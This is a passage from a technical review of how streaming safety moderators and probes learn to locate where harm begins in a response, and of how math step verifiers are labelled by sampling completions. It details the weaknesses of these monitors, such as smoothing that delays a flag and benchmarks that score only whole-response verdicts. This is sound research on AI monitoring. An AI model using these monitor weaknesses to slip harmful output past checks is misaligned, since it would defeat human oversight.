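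During training, tokens within 16 positions of a change from safe to unsafe text count more in the loss, with a weight of 3 in the corrective phase. For a 500-token response that turns harmful in the middle, this raises those 33 tokens' share of the loss from about 7% to 17%. The team trained a copy of the base guard on the corrective corpus, then averaged its parameters with those of the original to obtain the released moderator.

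Average F1 on the six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, above the 81.0 of the best Qwen3Guard-Stream model, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. The largest gains came on two benchmarks that contain mostly safe responses, many to prompts that sound harmful. On one of these, WildGuardTest, the moderator still missed 30% of harmful responses, slightly more than before.

The size of the improvement should be treated with caution because the team designed the corrective examples partly around the base guard's errors on the same six benchmarks. The team kept the test responses out of the training data and checked its choice of thresholds on held-out halves, which gave an F1 of 83.3. Neither precaution shows how well the correction would work on kinds of error absent from those benchmarks.

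Averaging the parameters also lost some of the improvement in timing. In an earlier round of training, the equal average caught 47.6% of onsets in the matched pairs and had a benchmark F1 of 81.0. The corrective model alone caught 72.6% but had an F1 of 76.3. The team attributes the lower F1 to corrective training, which they say narrows the range of scores and makes it harder to separate safe from unsafe responses with one threshold.

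The benchmarks may also reward the old habit, because they score only the verdict on the whole response. A moderator can therefore score well without locating the harm. Outside English, the training labels for HaloGuard's multilingual version mark every unsafe response as unsafe from the first token, yet the model scores 83.1 on a benchmark in 17 languages, compared with 75.8 for the best Qwen3Guard-Stream model. For an operator who needs to stop a response when harm begins, Lenin and colleagues suggest giving the corrective model more weight in the average and accepting a lower benchmark score.

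## Can a moderator learn where harm begins from response labels alone?

Labelling the onset of harm in every training response requires either many model calls or specially written data. Several developers avoid this by changing the loss so that a classifier learns to locate the onset from one verdict per response. A single harmful response gives no clue to where its harm begins, so the classifier has to compare responses. Text that also appears in harmless responses is probably harmless, while text that appears only in harmful ones is suspect. Each loss adds an assumption that helps the classifier use this contrast. *ADTGuard* (2026), which presents its own streaming moderator, still considers it an open problem to derive labels that vary from token to token directly from response labels.

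Let $z_t$ be the classifier's score at token $t$, which can be any number, and let

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

be the corresponding probability of harm. Scores of −3, 0 and 3 correspond to probabilities of about 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. Write $\ell(y,p)$ for the cross-entropy loss of a prediction $p$ when the label is $y$. Its derivative with respect to the score is $p_t - y$, so the label 1 pushes a token's score up with strength $1-p_t$, and the label 0 pushes it down with strength $p_t$. The losses differ in how they distribute these pushes.

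### The running maximum

*Constitutional Classifiers* describes a moderator built from a language model, with an extra output that predicts at every token whether the full response is harmful. Its loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(y, q_t) + \lambda L_{\text{next}},$$

where $L_{\text{next}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which the team adds to limit overfitting, and $\lambda$ is its weight. The simplest choice for $q_t$ is $p_t$. This copies the response's label to every token, and each token gets its own gradient. The alternative is the running maximum,

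$$q_t = \max_{s \le t}\, p_s.$$

The running maximum never falls. This matches how operators use a moderator, since they stop a response at the first flag and cannot reverse that decision.

Each term's gradient now goes only to the highest-scoring token so far. Suppose the classifier mistakenly gives token 20 of a harmless 500-token response a score of 0.9, and no other token scores higher. That token sets the maximum in 481 terms, and each of them pushes its score down. In a harmful response, the maximum stays high once the harm has appeared, so the tokens in a harmless closing paragraph don't need high scores.

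The running maximum weakens the pressure to forecast harm but doesn't remove it, because the terms before the harm still have the label 1. Suppose two 100-token responses share their first 50 tokens, and then one turns harmful. With copied labels, the best prediction for the shared opening is 1/2. With the running maximum, the opening sets the maximum for 50 terms of the harmful response and, if nothing later scores higher, for all 100 terms of the harmless one. If $p$ is the prediction for the opening, the gradients from the two responses cancel when $50(1-p) = 100p$, so $p$ settles at 1/3.

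*Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the running maximum improved performance but could make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token gets a gradient. Early in training, that token is largely a matter of chance. In a harmful response, the update raises its score, so it is likely to be the highest again next time, while the token where the harm begins may get no gradient at all. The team therefore blended the two choices:

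$$q_t = (1-\omega)\,p_t + \omega \max_{s \le t}\, p_s.$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training, so every token gets a gradient at first, and the maximum takes over once the scores are informative.

### Weighting tokens by their scores

*Constitutional Classifiers++* replaces the maximum with a softer version. It trains a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations a language model computes anyway as it writes. The team first smooths the scores by averaging them over the last $M$ tokens:

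$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

One stray high score then has little effect, and the gradient at each position spreads equally over the $M$ tokens in its window. The loss is a weighted average over positions,

$$L = \sum_t w_t\, \ell(y, \bar p_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_{s}/\tau}},$$

where $\bar p_t$ is the probability for the smoothed score. The formula for the weights is called a softmax, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply it favours high scores. A very high temperature gives the uniform loss, and a temperature near zero leaves only the highest-scoring position.

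Suppose a harmful response has nine harmless tokens with smoothed scores of −3 and one harmful token with +3. At temperature 1, each harmless token contributes $e^{-3} \approx 0.050$ to the denominator and the harmful one contributes $e^{3} \approx 20.1$. The nine together get

$$\frac{9 \times 0.050}{9 \times 0.050 + 20.1} \approx 2.2\%$$

of the weight, and the harmful token gets the other 97.8%. The table compares the resulting loss with the uniform one. It also gives the loss for a harmless response with the same ten scores, where the +3 is a false alarm.

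| Response | Uniform loss | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with one token at +3 | 2.75 | 0.11 |
| Harmless, with one token at +3 | 0.35 | 2.98 |

In the harmful response, the uniform loss is high because nine correct scores disagree with the copied label. The weighted loss gives those scores little weight. In the harmless response, the same weighting puts nearly all the loss on the false alarm. This asymmetry suits streaming, where one flag is enough to block the rest of the response. The asymmetry depends on weighting by the signed score rather than its absolute value. If −3 and +3 counted equally, all ten tokens would have the same weight, and the loss would again penalise confident harmless predictions before the harm.

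If training treats the weights as fixed numbers, the push on each smoothed score is $w_t(\bar p_t - y)$. The gradient can also flow through the weights, and the full derivative is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \bar z_t} = w_t\left[(\bar p_t - y) + \frac{\ell(y,\bar p_t) - L}{\tau}\right].$$

The extra term lowers the scores of tokens with above-average loss, because lower scores shift weight away from them. In the harmful response above, this term has a stronger effect than the copied label and pushes the nine harmless scores slightly further down.

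Even with fixed weights, the shared-opening problem is milder than under the uniform loss. The *SingProbe Technical Report* explains that the weights add up to 1 within each response, so a harmless opening carries more weight in a response with no harmful passage. Suppose a harmless response contains the same nine tokens and one more harmless token, all with scores of −3. Each token has a weight of 0.1 in that response, which pushes each shared token's score down with a strength of 0.0047. The harmful response pushes the score up with a strength of only 0.0023, so the score keeps falling. Under the uniform loss, the upward push would be 0.095, and the score would climb back towards zero, a probability of one half.

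This protection is limited. In the example, the balance reverses if the opening leads to harm more than about twice as often as it leads to a harmless ending, so some forecasting remains. The protection also weakens as responses get longer. With 999 harmless tokens instead of nine, the harmless tokens would hold 71% of the weight, and the copied label would again account for most of the loss.

A similar dilution affects classifiers that use a softmax to combine token scores into one verdict. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on very long ones. A probe with learned softmax weights missed 88% of the long attack prompts and raised no false alarms on long harmless ones. With a hard maximum in place of the softmax, the probe missed no attacks but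 flagged 44% of the harmless prompts. A probe that used the highest average score across ten-token windows missed 3% and flagged 1.2%. Training the softmax probe on long prompts also solved most of the problem, but at 22 times the training cost. These probes classify whole prompts, so the results compare ways to combine scores and don't test whether a probe can locate where harm begins.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* tested smoothing and weighting separately and together. The probe let through the most harmful exchanges with neither. Each change helped, and the combination worked best, ahead of both the running maximum and the blended version. The best smoothing window was about 16 tokens, and much longer windows did worse. The running maximum may still work better for the earlier paper's moderator, since that was a fine-tuned language model and not a linear probe.

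In these tests, a flag anywhere in the exchange counted as a success, so they don't show whether the probe fired in the right place. Smoothing the scores also delays the flag. If the scores jump from −3 to +3 when harm begins, a 16-token average stays at or below zero for the first eight harmful tokens. In use, the team replaces the window with an average that gives recent tokens more weight, so the delay depends on how quickly those weights decline.

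### Fixing the two ends

A different approach is to assume labels for the parts of a response where a guess seems safest. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, treat the first $N$ tokens of every response as harmless and give the last $N$ tokens the response's label, with $N = 10$. Two further terms constrain the scores in between:

$$L = \frac{1}{2N}\left[\sum_{t \le N} \ell(0,p_t) + \sum_{t > T-N} \ell(y,p_t)\right] + \lambda_1\,\text{mean}\,|z_t - z_{t-1}| + \lambda_2\,\text{mean}\,\max(0,\, z_{t-1} - z_t).$$

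The term with $\lambda_1$ penalises every change in the score, which favours long flat stretches. The term with $\lambda_2$ penalises only falls, on the reasoning that a prefix stays harmful once it has become harmful. The formula above follows the paper's description, but the formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign and would penalise rises, presumably by mistake.

In a 500-token response, only 20 tokens get a gradient from a label. The other 480 get theirs from terms that link neighbouring scores, which don't indicate where the score should rise. If the score never falls, the changes between neighbours add up to the last score minus the first, whether the score rises at token 11, at token 490 or gradually in between. The classifier has to locate the rise from what it has learned about similar text near the ends of other responses.

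The assumption about the opening is also questionable for existing data. Lenin and colleagues found that unsafe responses there rarely contain safe text before the harm. Many may still open with a few innocuous words, but a response can start giving instructions within its first ten tokens.

Li, Wu and colleagues combine the loss with a classifier that keeps a running memory of the evidence so far, and the two seem to depend on each other. On responses to WildGuard prompts, counting a response as flagged if any of its tokens was, a simple probe had an F1 of 0.50. Adding only the loss lowered this to 0.41, adding only the memory raised it to 0.51, and adding both raised it to 0.83. On S-Eval prompts, the loss helped even without the memory, raising F1 from 0.78 to 0.85. One possible explanation for the drop on WildGuard is that the loss requires the score to stay high after the harmful passage,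 which is hard for a classifier without a memory.

### Waiting until predictions differ

The Ant Group team behind SingProbe objects that softmax weights can amplify early mistakes. Before a probe has learned much, some harmless token may have a high score by chance. The loss then concentrates on that token, and in a harmful response it pushes the score higher still. The *SingProbe Technical Report* therefore weights tokens by their predicted probabilities and adds a factor $\beta$ that stays near zero until those probabilities spread out:

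$$w_t = \frac{e^{\beta p_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\beta p_s/\tau}}, \qquad \beta = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{std}(p)}{c}\right).$$

$\text{std}(p)$ is the standard deviation of the predictions across a training batch, and $c$ is a constant that sets how much spread is needed for full weighting. If every prediction is close to 0.5, $\beta$ is near zero and every token gets almost the same gradient. As the predictions separate, more of the gradient goes to tokens with high predicted risk. The blended loss in *Constitutional Classifiers* also starts out uniform, but it changes on a fixed schedule, while SingProbe's weighting depends on how spread out the classifier's predictions are.

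Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, this weighting is much weaker than one based on raw scores at the same temperature. In the ten-token example with $\beta = 1$, the nine harmless tokens would keep 78% of the weight at a temperature of 1 and about 0.1% at a temperature of 0.1. The temperature therefore matters at least as much as the delayed start.

### Comparing the losses

The Ant Group team built SingStreamBench to test whether moderators react at the right place. The team took responses from existing safety datasets and kept only those whose labels three language models all confirmed. It then created variants that should expose a moderator relying on shortcuts. Some pair a harmful request with a refusal, and some put background information or a disclaimer before a harmful answer. In others, a model continues a safe opening safely, or the user asks several questions, only one of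 which is harmful.

A language model then reads each response one sentence at a time, judging all the text so far. It stops at the first prefix it judges unsafe, and the onset is the start of the last sentence in that prefix. If that sentence begins innocuously, the onset comes before the first harmful word. People checked the 210 responses in the core set, while the full set has 2,428.

The team measured performance by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At token level, the items are single tokens. At response level, they are whole responses, and each response's score is the highest score among its tokens.

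The table compares four probes that share training data, base model and architecture and differ only in training method. The averages also include FineHarm, whose token labels come from sentence judgments and a grammar rule.

| Loss | Token AUC, SingStreamBench | Token AUC, full set | Token AUC, FineHarm | Average token AUC | Average response AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.947 | 0.923 | 0.974 |
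| Softmax-weighted | 0.953 | 0.934 | 0.956 | 0.948 | 0.988 |
| Kelp | 0.909 | 0.898 | 0.951 | 0.919 | 0.991 |
| SingProbe | 0.960 | 0.929 | 0.955 | 0.948 | 0.989 |

Weighting tokens by predicted risk clearly improves on the uniform loss, mainly on the two sets with many safe openings. On FineHarm the gain is under one point. SingProbe and the softmax-weighted loss are nearly tied, and each leads on one version of SingStreamBench. The risk of amplifying early mistakes therefore made little difference to token-level results here, although SingProbe averaged a higher F1 on eight response benchmarks (0.873 against 0.865).

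Kelp's loss has the highest AUC for separating harmful responses from harmless ones, but it is the worst at separating harmful tokens from harmless ones. This is consistent with the loss not specifying where the rise should occur. However, the common architecture also replaced Kelp's memory with an attention layer, and experiments by Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that their loss depends on the classifier it is paired with. The comparison is therefore a better test of the losses than of the complete systems.

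A moderator can have a high token AUC without finding where harm begins. Suppose it classifies every response correctly but gives all tokens in a response the same score. It would rank harmful tokens above all tokens in harmless responses and tie them with the harmless tokens that precede harm. If those preceding tokens make up a share $q$ of all harmless tokens, the AUC is $1 - q/2$, or 0.925 when $q = 0.15$. The difference in AUC between two losses on the same benchmark is therefore more informative than either AUC alone.

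The probe's scores also still partly reflect whether harm is likely to follow. The Ant Group team took 500 prefixes labelled safe, recorded SingProbe's score at the last token of each, and sampled eight continuations of each. Another guard model classified 12% of the continuations as unsafe overall, with about 2% after the lowest-scoring prefixes and 43% after the highest-scoring ones. The team considers this useful for steering a model away from harmful continuations, but it makes the scores less reliable for finding where harm begins.

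### Selecting features instead of training

Fang and colleagues' method, NExT-Guard, works without training a moderator. It assumes that when a guard trained to judge finished responses processes a response, its internal activations already contain signs of harm along the way. To isolate those signs, the method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at any token. Researchers can often match individual features to recognisable concepts.

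The selection uses only response labels. For each response, Fang and colleagues record the highest value that each feature reaches at any token, then compare these values between unsafe and safe responses:

$$s_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_j^{\text{safe}}}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of feature $j$'s highest values in each group. The moderator typically uses the 32 features with the largest $s_j$. While a model writes, the risk at token $t$ is the sum of those features' current values, each multiplied by its $s_j$. The moderator stops the response when this sum passes a threshold. The method uses no gradients and locates harm by the token at which the features become active.

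*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a paper on detecting false statements, notes that taking the maximum of each feature, instead of the maximum token score, can combine evidence from separate places because the features can peak at different tokens. Such a classifier could in principle flag a text in which one sentence gives a woman's address and another gives the hours she walks home. NExT-Guard uses these maxima only to choose its features. At run time it adds up feature values at a single token, so it can detect such a combination only if the activations at that token already reflect both sentences.

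NExT-Guard averaged an F1 of 84.3 on three response benchmarks, compared with 77.0 for the best moderator trained on token labels, a version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. Nearly all of this lead comes from SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 63.7. NExT-Guard was 3.4 points behind on BeaverTails, and the two were almost equal on Aegis 2.0. Fang and colleagues selected features using responses from public safety benchmarks, which may have helped the method match how some of those datasets define harm.

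Fang and colleagues also checked NExT-Guard's timing on the 300 responses in which people had marked where harm begins. For each moderator, they plotted how far through the responses it first fired and compared the distribution with that of the human-marked onsets. NExT-Guard's distribution closely followed the human one, while the two guards trained on token labels, Qwen3Guard-Stream and the FineHarm monitor, tended to fire noticeably earlier.

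Comparing distributions is better evidence for the second finding than for the first. If a guard's firing points are earlier on average than the human onsets, it must fire too early in at least some responses. But matching distributions don't show that a guard fires at the right place in each response. Suppose one response turns harmful a fifth of the way through and another three-fifths of the way through. A guard that fires at three-fifths in the first and one-fifth in the second is wrong in both, even though the distribution of its firing points matches the human one exactly.

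## How are reasoning steps labelled by sampling continuations?

When each response carries only one label, a classifier has to locate the harm by comparing many finished texts. In mathematics, a developer can collect more evidence about a single solution, because a program can check new final answers with very little computation. The developer cuts the solution off after a step, has a model write the rest several times, and counts how many of these completions reach the right answer. This is a Monte Carlo method, which means it uses random sampling to estimate a quantity, in this case the value of the prefix for that model. No person has to read the steps, but the developer needs to know the right answer to each problem.

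### Hard and soft labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used this method to train a step verifier without human step labels. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A model that they call the completer writes $N$ completions from the prefix that ends with step $t$. If the completions give the answers $a_1, \ldots, a_N$ and the correct answer is $a^*$, the step can get either of two labels:

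$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*], \qquad y_t^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The soft label is the share of completions that succeed, and the hard label records only whether any completion succeeds. Wang and colleagues sampled eight completions per step with a 7-billion-parameter completer, for about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to competition problems. They trained on the hard labels, mainly because a language model can learn them as a choice between two special tokens. On 500 competition problems with 256 candidate solutions each, the step verifier picked a correct solution 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points more often than an outcome verifier did, depending on which model wrote the solutions. On grade-school problems, the advantage was 0.7 to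 1.4 points.

In the rectangle example, the model's chance of success after each of the five steps was 0.5, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.0, and step 3 contained the mistake. With many samples, the soft labels approach these numbers. With eight samples per step, the hard label of step 3 is "correct" if at least one completion reaches the correct answer, which happens with probability $1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$. The first step labelled incorrect is therefore step 3 about 43% of the time, step 4 about 24% of the time and step 5 about 32% of the time.

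### Searching for the first error

Sampling at every step takes a lot of compute. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SAPO*, consider 10,000 problems with ten solutions each and eight steps per solution. Sampling eight completions from each of the resulting 800,000 prefixes would produce 6.4 million completions.

At Google, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the cost with a method called OmegaPRM. Under the first-error convention, a verifier needs to know only where the first mistake is, so they look for it by binary search. Suppose a solution has 16 steps, a wrong final answer, and its first mistake at step 11:

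1. Sample from the prefix that ends at step 8. Some completions succeed, so the mistake must come later.
2. Sample after step 12. All completions fail, so the mistake is in steps 9 to 12.
3. Sample after step 10. Some succeed, which leaves steps 11 and 12.
4. Sample after step 11. All fail, so step 11 is the first mistake.

With eight completions per check, the search takes 32 completions, whereas checking all 16 steps takes 128. The number of checks in the search grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

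The search is valid only if at least one completion succeeds from every prefix before the first mistake and none succeeds from any prefix that contains it. Luo and colleagues state this assumption as "no false positives or negatives". If a completion sampled after step 12 had recovered from the mistake, the search would have moved on to steps 13 to 16 and never returned to step 11.

Binary search can also be more accurate than a full scan because it makes fewer checks. Suppose each of the ten correct prefixes in this example has a 30% chance of success per completion, and no completion recovers from the mistake. The chance that eight completions from one correct prefix all fail is then 6%. A scan that stops at the first prefix whose eight completions all fail gets past all ten correct prefixes 55% of the time. The binary search samples from two of them, after steps 8 and 10, and finds the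 mistake 89% of the time.

Luo and colleagues also keep the completions in a tree, so that a later search can start from any of them. They favour completions that reach a wrong answer from a prefix with a high success rate, because a verifier should learn from mistakes that the model could have avoided. The method produced more than 1.5 million step labels. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) returned to plain sampling because tree search is hard to run in parallel, since each action depends on earlier results. They report that plain sampling gave comparable results.

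Others have shortened the search by choosing a better starting point. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, found in 22,000 wrong solutions that the first mistake tends to come earlier in harder problems. They therefore start the search earlier and sample more completions when the completer rarely solves the problem. This cut labelling work by 64% compared with a sequential scan. Chen and colleagues use the largest drop in the current verifier's scores to guess the likely position of the mistake, then sample only just before and just after that step. This took between a third and a half of the time and computation needed to label every step. If the guess is wrong, however, they correct only the label next to it, so the position of the mistake can remain unknown.

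A developer can also avoid the search by inserting the mistake. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) applies binary search to about 553,000 wrong solutions to problems with diagrams. It adds about 302,000 solutions in which a language model inserted a misreading of a condition in the diagram and continued from there. The position of the change is known in advance, as it is in the harmful continuations that Lenin and colleagues built.

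### Two kinds of wrong label

Sampled labels can be wrong in both directions. Suppose a prefix is correct but leads to hard algebra, and the completer succeeds from it only 10% of the time. Eight completions all fail with probability $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$, and when they do, the last correct step is labelled as a mistake. Ding and colleagues call this under-estimation. In over-estimation, the opposite error, the completer recovers from a mistake and the wrong step is labelled correct.

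More samples make the first error less likely but the second more likely. With 64 completions, the correct prefix gets the wrong label only 0.1% of the time. But step 3 of the rectangle solution also has a success rate of 10%, so 64 completions would label that mistake correct 99.9% of the time. More sampling from this completer cannot separate the two prefixes, because they have the same chance of success. A step verifier is supposed to detect whether the reasoning is right, but this method measures whether the model can still succeed.

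A solution that reaches the right answer is a successful completion of each of its own prefixes, so an accurate hard label must mark every step correct, including any wrong ones. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that sampling cannot find these errors, which are common in solutions that reach the right answer to hard problems.

The labels also depend on the completer. Ding and colleagues had four models label the solutions in PROCESSBENCH, where experts had marked the first mistake. Under-estimation was concentrated in problems that the completer rarely solved. For the stronger Qwen models, over-estimation was concentrated in problems that they usually solved, because they could repair a mistake in those. The labels would barely distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones if a very capable model could finish an easy problem from almost any prefix, or if a weak model could finish an olympiad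 problem from almost none.

A stronger completer does not always produce better labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven Qwen2.5 models with the human step labels in PRM800K. The hard labels matched the human labels for 61% to 67% of steps. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 66.5%, while a general model with 32 billion reached 63.1%.

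A verifier trained on such labels can learn both errors. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a verifier trained on sampled labels gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. In another solution, it gave only 40.3 to a correct conversion from base 3 to base 10.

### Sampled, judge-made and human labels

Zhang and colleagues compared three sources of step labels by training 7-billion-parameter verifiers from the same starting model. They labelled the steps of 860,000 solutions twice, once by sampling and once by asking a 72-billion-parameter language model to judge them. The third source was the human labels in PRM800K. The table gives F1 on the four parts of PROCESSBENCH, from easiest to hardest, and the share of right answers when the verifier chose among eight solutions, averaged over seven other benchmarks.

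| Labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Sampled, new data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

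Sampled labels gave the best results on grade-school problems and did very badly on olympiad problems. On OlympiadBench, the verifier trained on the new sampled data approved only 41% of the sound solutions, while the verifiers trained on the judge's labels and the human labels approved 97% and 87%. Under-estimation would produce this result, since many correct steps are labelled as mistakes when the completer rarely solves such problems. But the verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's data erred in the opposite direction, approving 94% of the sound solutions and locating the mistake in only 7% of the flawed ones. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the data, and a developer can't remove it just by making the verifier stricter or more lenient.

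The order nearly reverses when the verifiers choose among eight solutions. That test counts only final answers, and sampling estimates the chance of reaching the right one. The differences are small, though, and a simple majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than any of these verifiers.

Zhang and colleagues then applied their agreement filter, which kept the roughly 40% of solutions where sampling and the judge placed the first mistake at the same step. A verifier trained on this smaller set scored far better on PROCESSBENCH than one trained on all the sampled labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. In this experiment, the filter reduced the training data needed but did not clearly improve on using all the judge's labels.

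The released verifiers were trained on 1.5 million solutions, selected from an initial 3 million. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on PROCESSBENCH. The judge scored only 61.2 when asked to find the mistakes directly, so the verifier did more than copy it. The improvement was especially large on solutions with a right answer but a wrong step. The released verifier located the mistake in 54% of these on average, compared with 38% for the verifier trained on human labels and 4% for the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data.

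In the same project, Zhang and colleagues tested ways to turn success counts into labels. Hard and soft labels gave the same F1 before filtering (40.2), but hard labels were clearly better after it. They also tried thresholds from one to seven successes out of eight, calling a step correct only if its count exceeded the threshold. Results got worse as the threshold rose. A higher threshold catches more mistakes from which the completer sometimes recovers, but it also rejects more correct steps in hard problems.

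Sampling may be unnecessary when a model can already judge the steps well. In the same comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 on PROCESSBENCH without training for the task, well above the released verifiers. Sampling remains useful when a developer has reliable final answers but no model that can judge the steps.

### Correcting the noise

One way to correct sampled labels is to account for the difficulty of the problem. Sun and colleagues divide the success rate after a step by the success rate from the bare question, and call the step correct if the ratio is above 0.5. They chose this threshold by examining 1,000 human-labelled steps. They also weight each completion by its log-perplexity, intending to reflect how likely it was. But log-perplexity is higher for less likely text, so the printed formula gives unlikely completions more weight. With only 50,000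 labelled steps, their verifier chose better answers than one trained on Math-Shepherd's data.

Ding and colleagues use the same ratio in a different way. Let $c_t$ be the success rate after step $t$, $c_0$ the success rate from the bare question, and $e$ the first step from which all completions fail. The label is

$$\hat y_t = \begin{cases}\min(c_t/c_0,\ 1) & \text{if } e - t \le 2,\\ 1 & \text{for earlier steps.}\end{cases}$$

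The completer often recovers from a mistake for a step or two before it starts to fail every time, so the two steps before $e$ get graded labels because either may contain the mistake. The table shows the labels each rule gives the rectangle solution, where the initial success rate was 0.4, assuming enough samples to measure every success rate accurately.

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (the mistake) | Step 4 | Step 5 |
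|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hard label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ratio above 0.5 (Sun and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Graded near the first failure (Ding and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Both corrections improve on the hard label here, but they change what the label measures, from whether the model can still succeed to whether its chance of success has fallen. A correct step that leads into difficult algebra could still get a low label.

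To limit that problem, Ding and colleagues sample only for problems that the completer usually solves, which would probably exclude this one. They use solutions to such problems that reach the right answer without checking the steps. On PROCESSBENCH, the full procedure reduced the share of wrong labels from 56% to 19% for one completer and from 52% to 29% for another. A verifier trained on 101,000 solutions labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 56.8, about the same as the verifier trained on human labels. With 197,000 solutions and two more completers, the score rose to 59.1.

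Ding and colleagues report a gain of 39.2 points, but this is measured from the 19.9 scored by the untrained model when prompted as a judge. A better measure of the correction's effect comes from an experiment in which they also filtered the data by agreement with a 32-billion-parameter judge. With 100,000 solutions in each case, F1 was 52.5 without the correction and 60.8 with it. In a small check, the verifier found 15 of 20 calculation errors, but 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones.

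Xie and colleagues correct the two kinds of wrong label separately. For over-estimation, a 7-billion-parameter judge checks whether each successful completion explicitly revises the step. If it does, the completion counts as a failure for that step. In the rectangle solution, a completion that states the width should be 5 would no longer make "w = 6" look correct, but one that switched to the right width without comment might still do so.

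To correct under-estimation, they use the verifier itself. After a first round of training, they replace a step's label with the verifier's prediction if the two differ by more than 0.3, then train again. Two further rounds use thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1. This works if the verifier has learned enough from the accurate labels to recognise the inaccurate ones, but it can also reinforce the verifier's consistent mistakes. On PROCESSBENCH, F1 rose from 30.4 with plain sampled labels to 44.3 with the judge and 57.4 after the repeated training, all from the same 128,000 solutions.

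Adaptive sampling addresses a different source of error, the small number of completions. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) start with six completions per prefix and add more, up to 32, while the estimated success rate remains uncertain. Prefixes with success rates near one half got 20 completions on average, and those with rates below 0.2 or above 0.8 got about seven.

This allocation suits the soft labels on which Ma and colleagues train, but it would help hard labels much less, because those depend mainly on whether the success rate is zero or just low. After seven failures in a row, a 95% interval of the kind they use still extends to 35%, and a prefix with a 10% success rate produces seven straight failures nearly half the time.

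Ma and colleagues measured how often their verifier leads to right answers and did not report a PROCESSBENCH score. When it chose among four solutions, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 0.8 to 3.3 points higher than with a verifier trained on PRM800K. They took some training problems from MATH500, one of those benchmarks, so part of the advantage may come from familiarity with the problems. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of adaptive sampling, because the two verifiers were trained on different solutions.

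The corrected labels still leave a weakness on hard problems. The table compares each 7-billion-parameter verifier's average F1 with the share of sound OlympiadBench solutions it approved.

| Training labels | Average F1 | Sound olympiad solutions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled (Xie and colleagues) | 30.4 | 60% |
| Sampled, self-corrections removed (Xie and colleagues) | 44.3 | 61% |
| The same, with repeated relabelling (Xie and colleagues) | 57.4 | 61% |
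| Sampled and corrected (Ding and colleagues, 197,000 solutions) | 59.1 | 48% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 87% |
| Sampling and judge agree (Zhang and colleagues) | 73.5 | 86% |

Xie and colleagues' corrections helped their verifier find more mistakes, but it still rejected about two in five sound olympiad solutions, roughly the same share as with uncorrected sampled labels. Ding and colleagues' verifier rejected about half. Of the verifiers trained on sampled labels, only the one whose labels a large judge had also confirmed came close to the rejection rate of a verifier trained on human labels.

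## Can a step verifier be trained from final answers without labelling any step?

Sampling completions turns one checked answer into a set of step labels, but it takes a lot of computation and many of the labels are wrong. A developer can instead train a verifier directly on whole solutions and their final verdicts, so that it learns which steps matter. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls verifiers trained without step labels "implicit PRMs". The simplest method copies the verdict to every step as its label. *FreePRM* (2025) does this but adds a "buffer" probability to those for "correct" and "incorrect", which the verifier can use when a step's copied label looks doubtful. Other methods build the step scores into the calculation of the verdict, and one recent method works without final answers.

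### Scores from a ratio of probabilities

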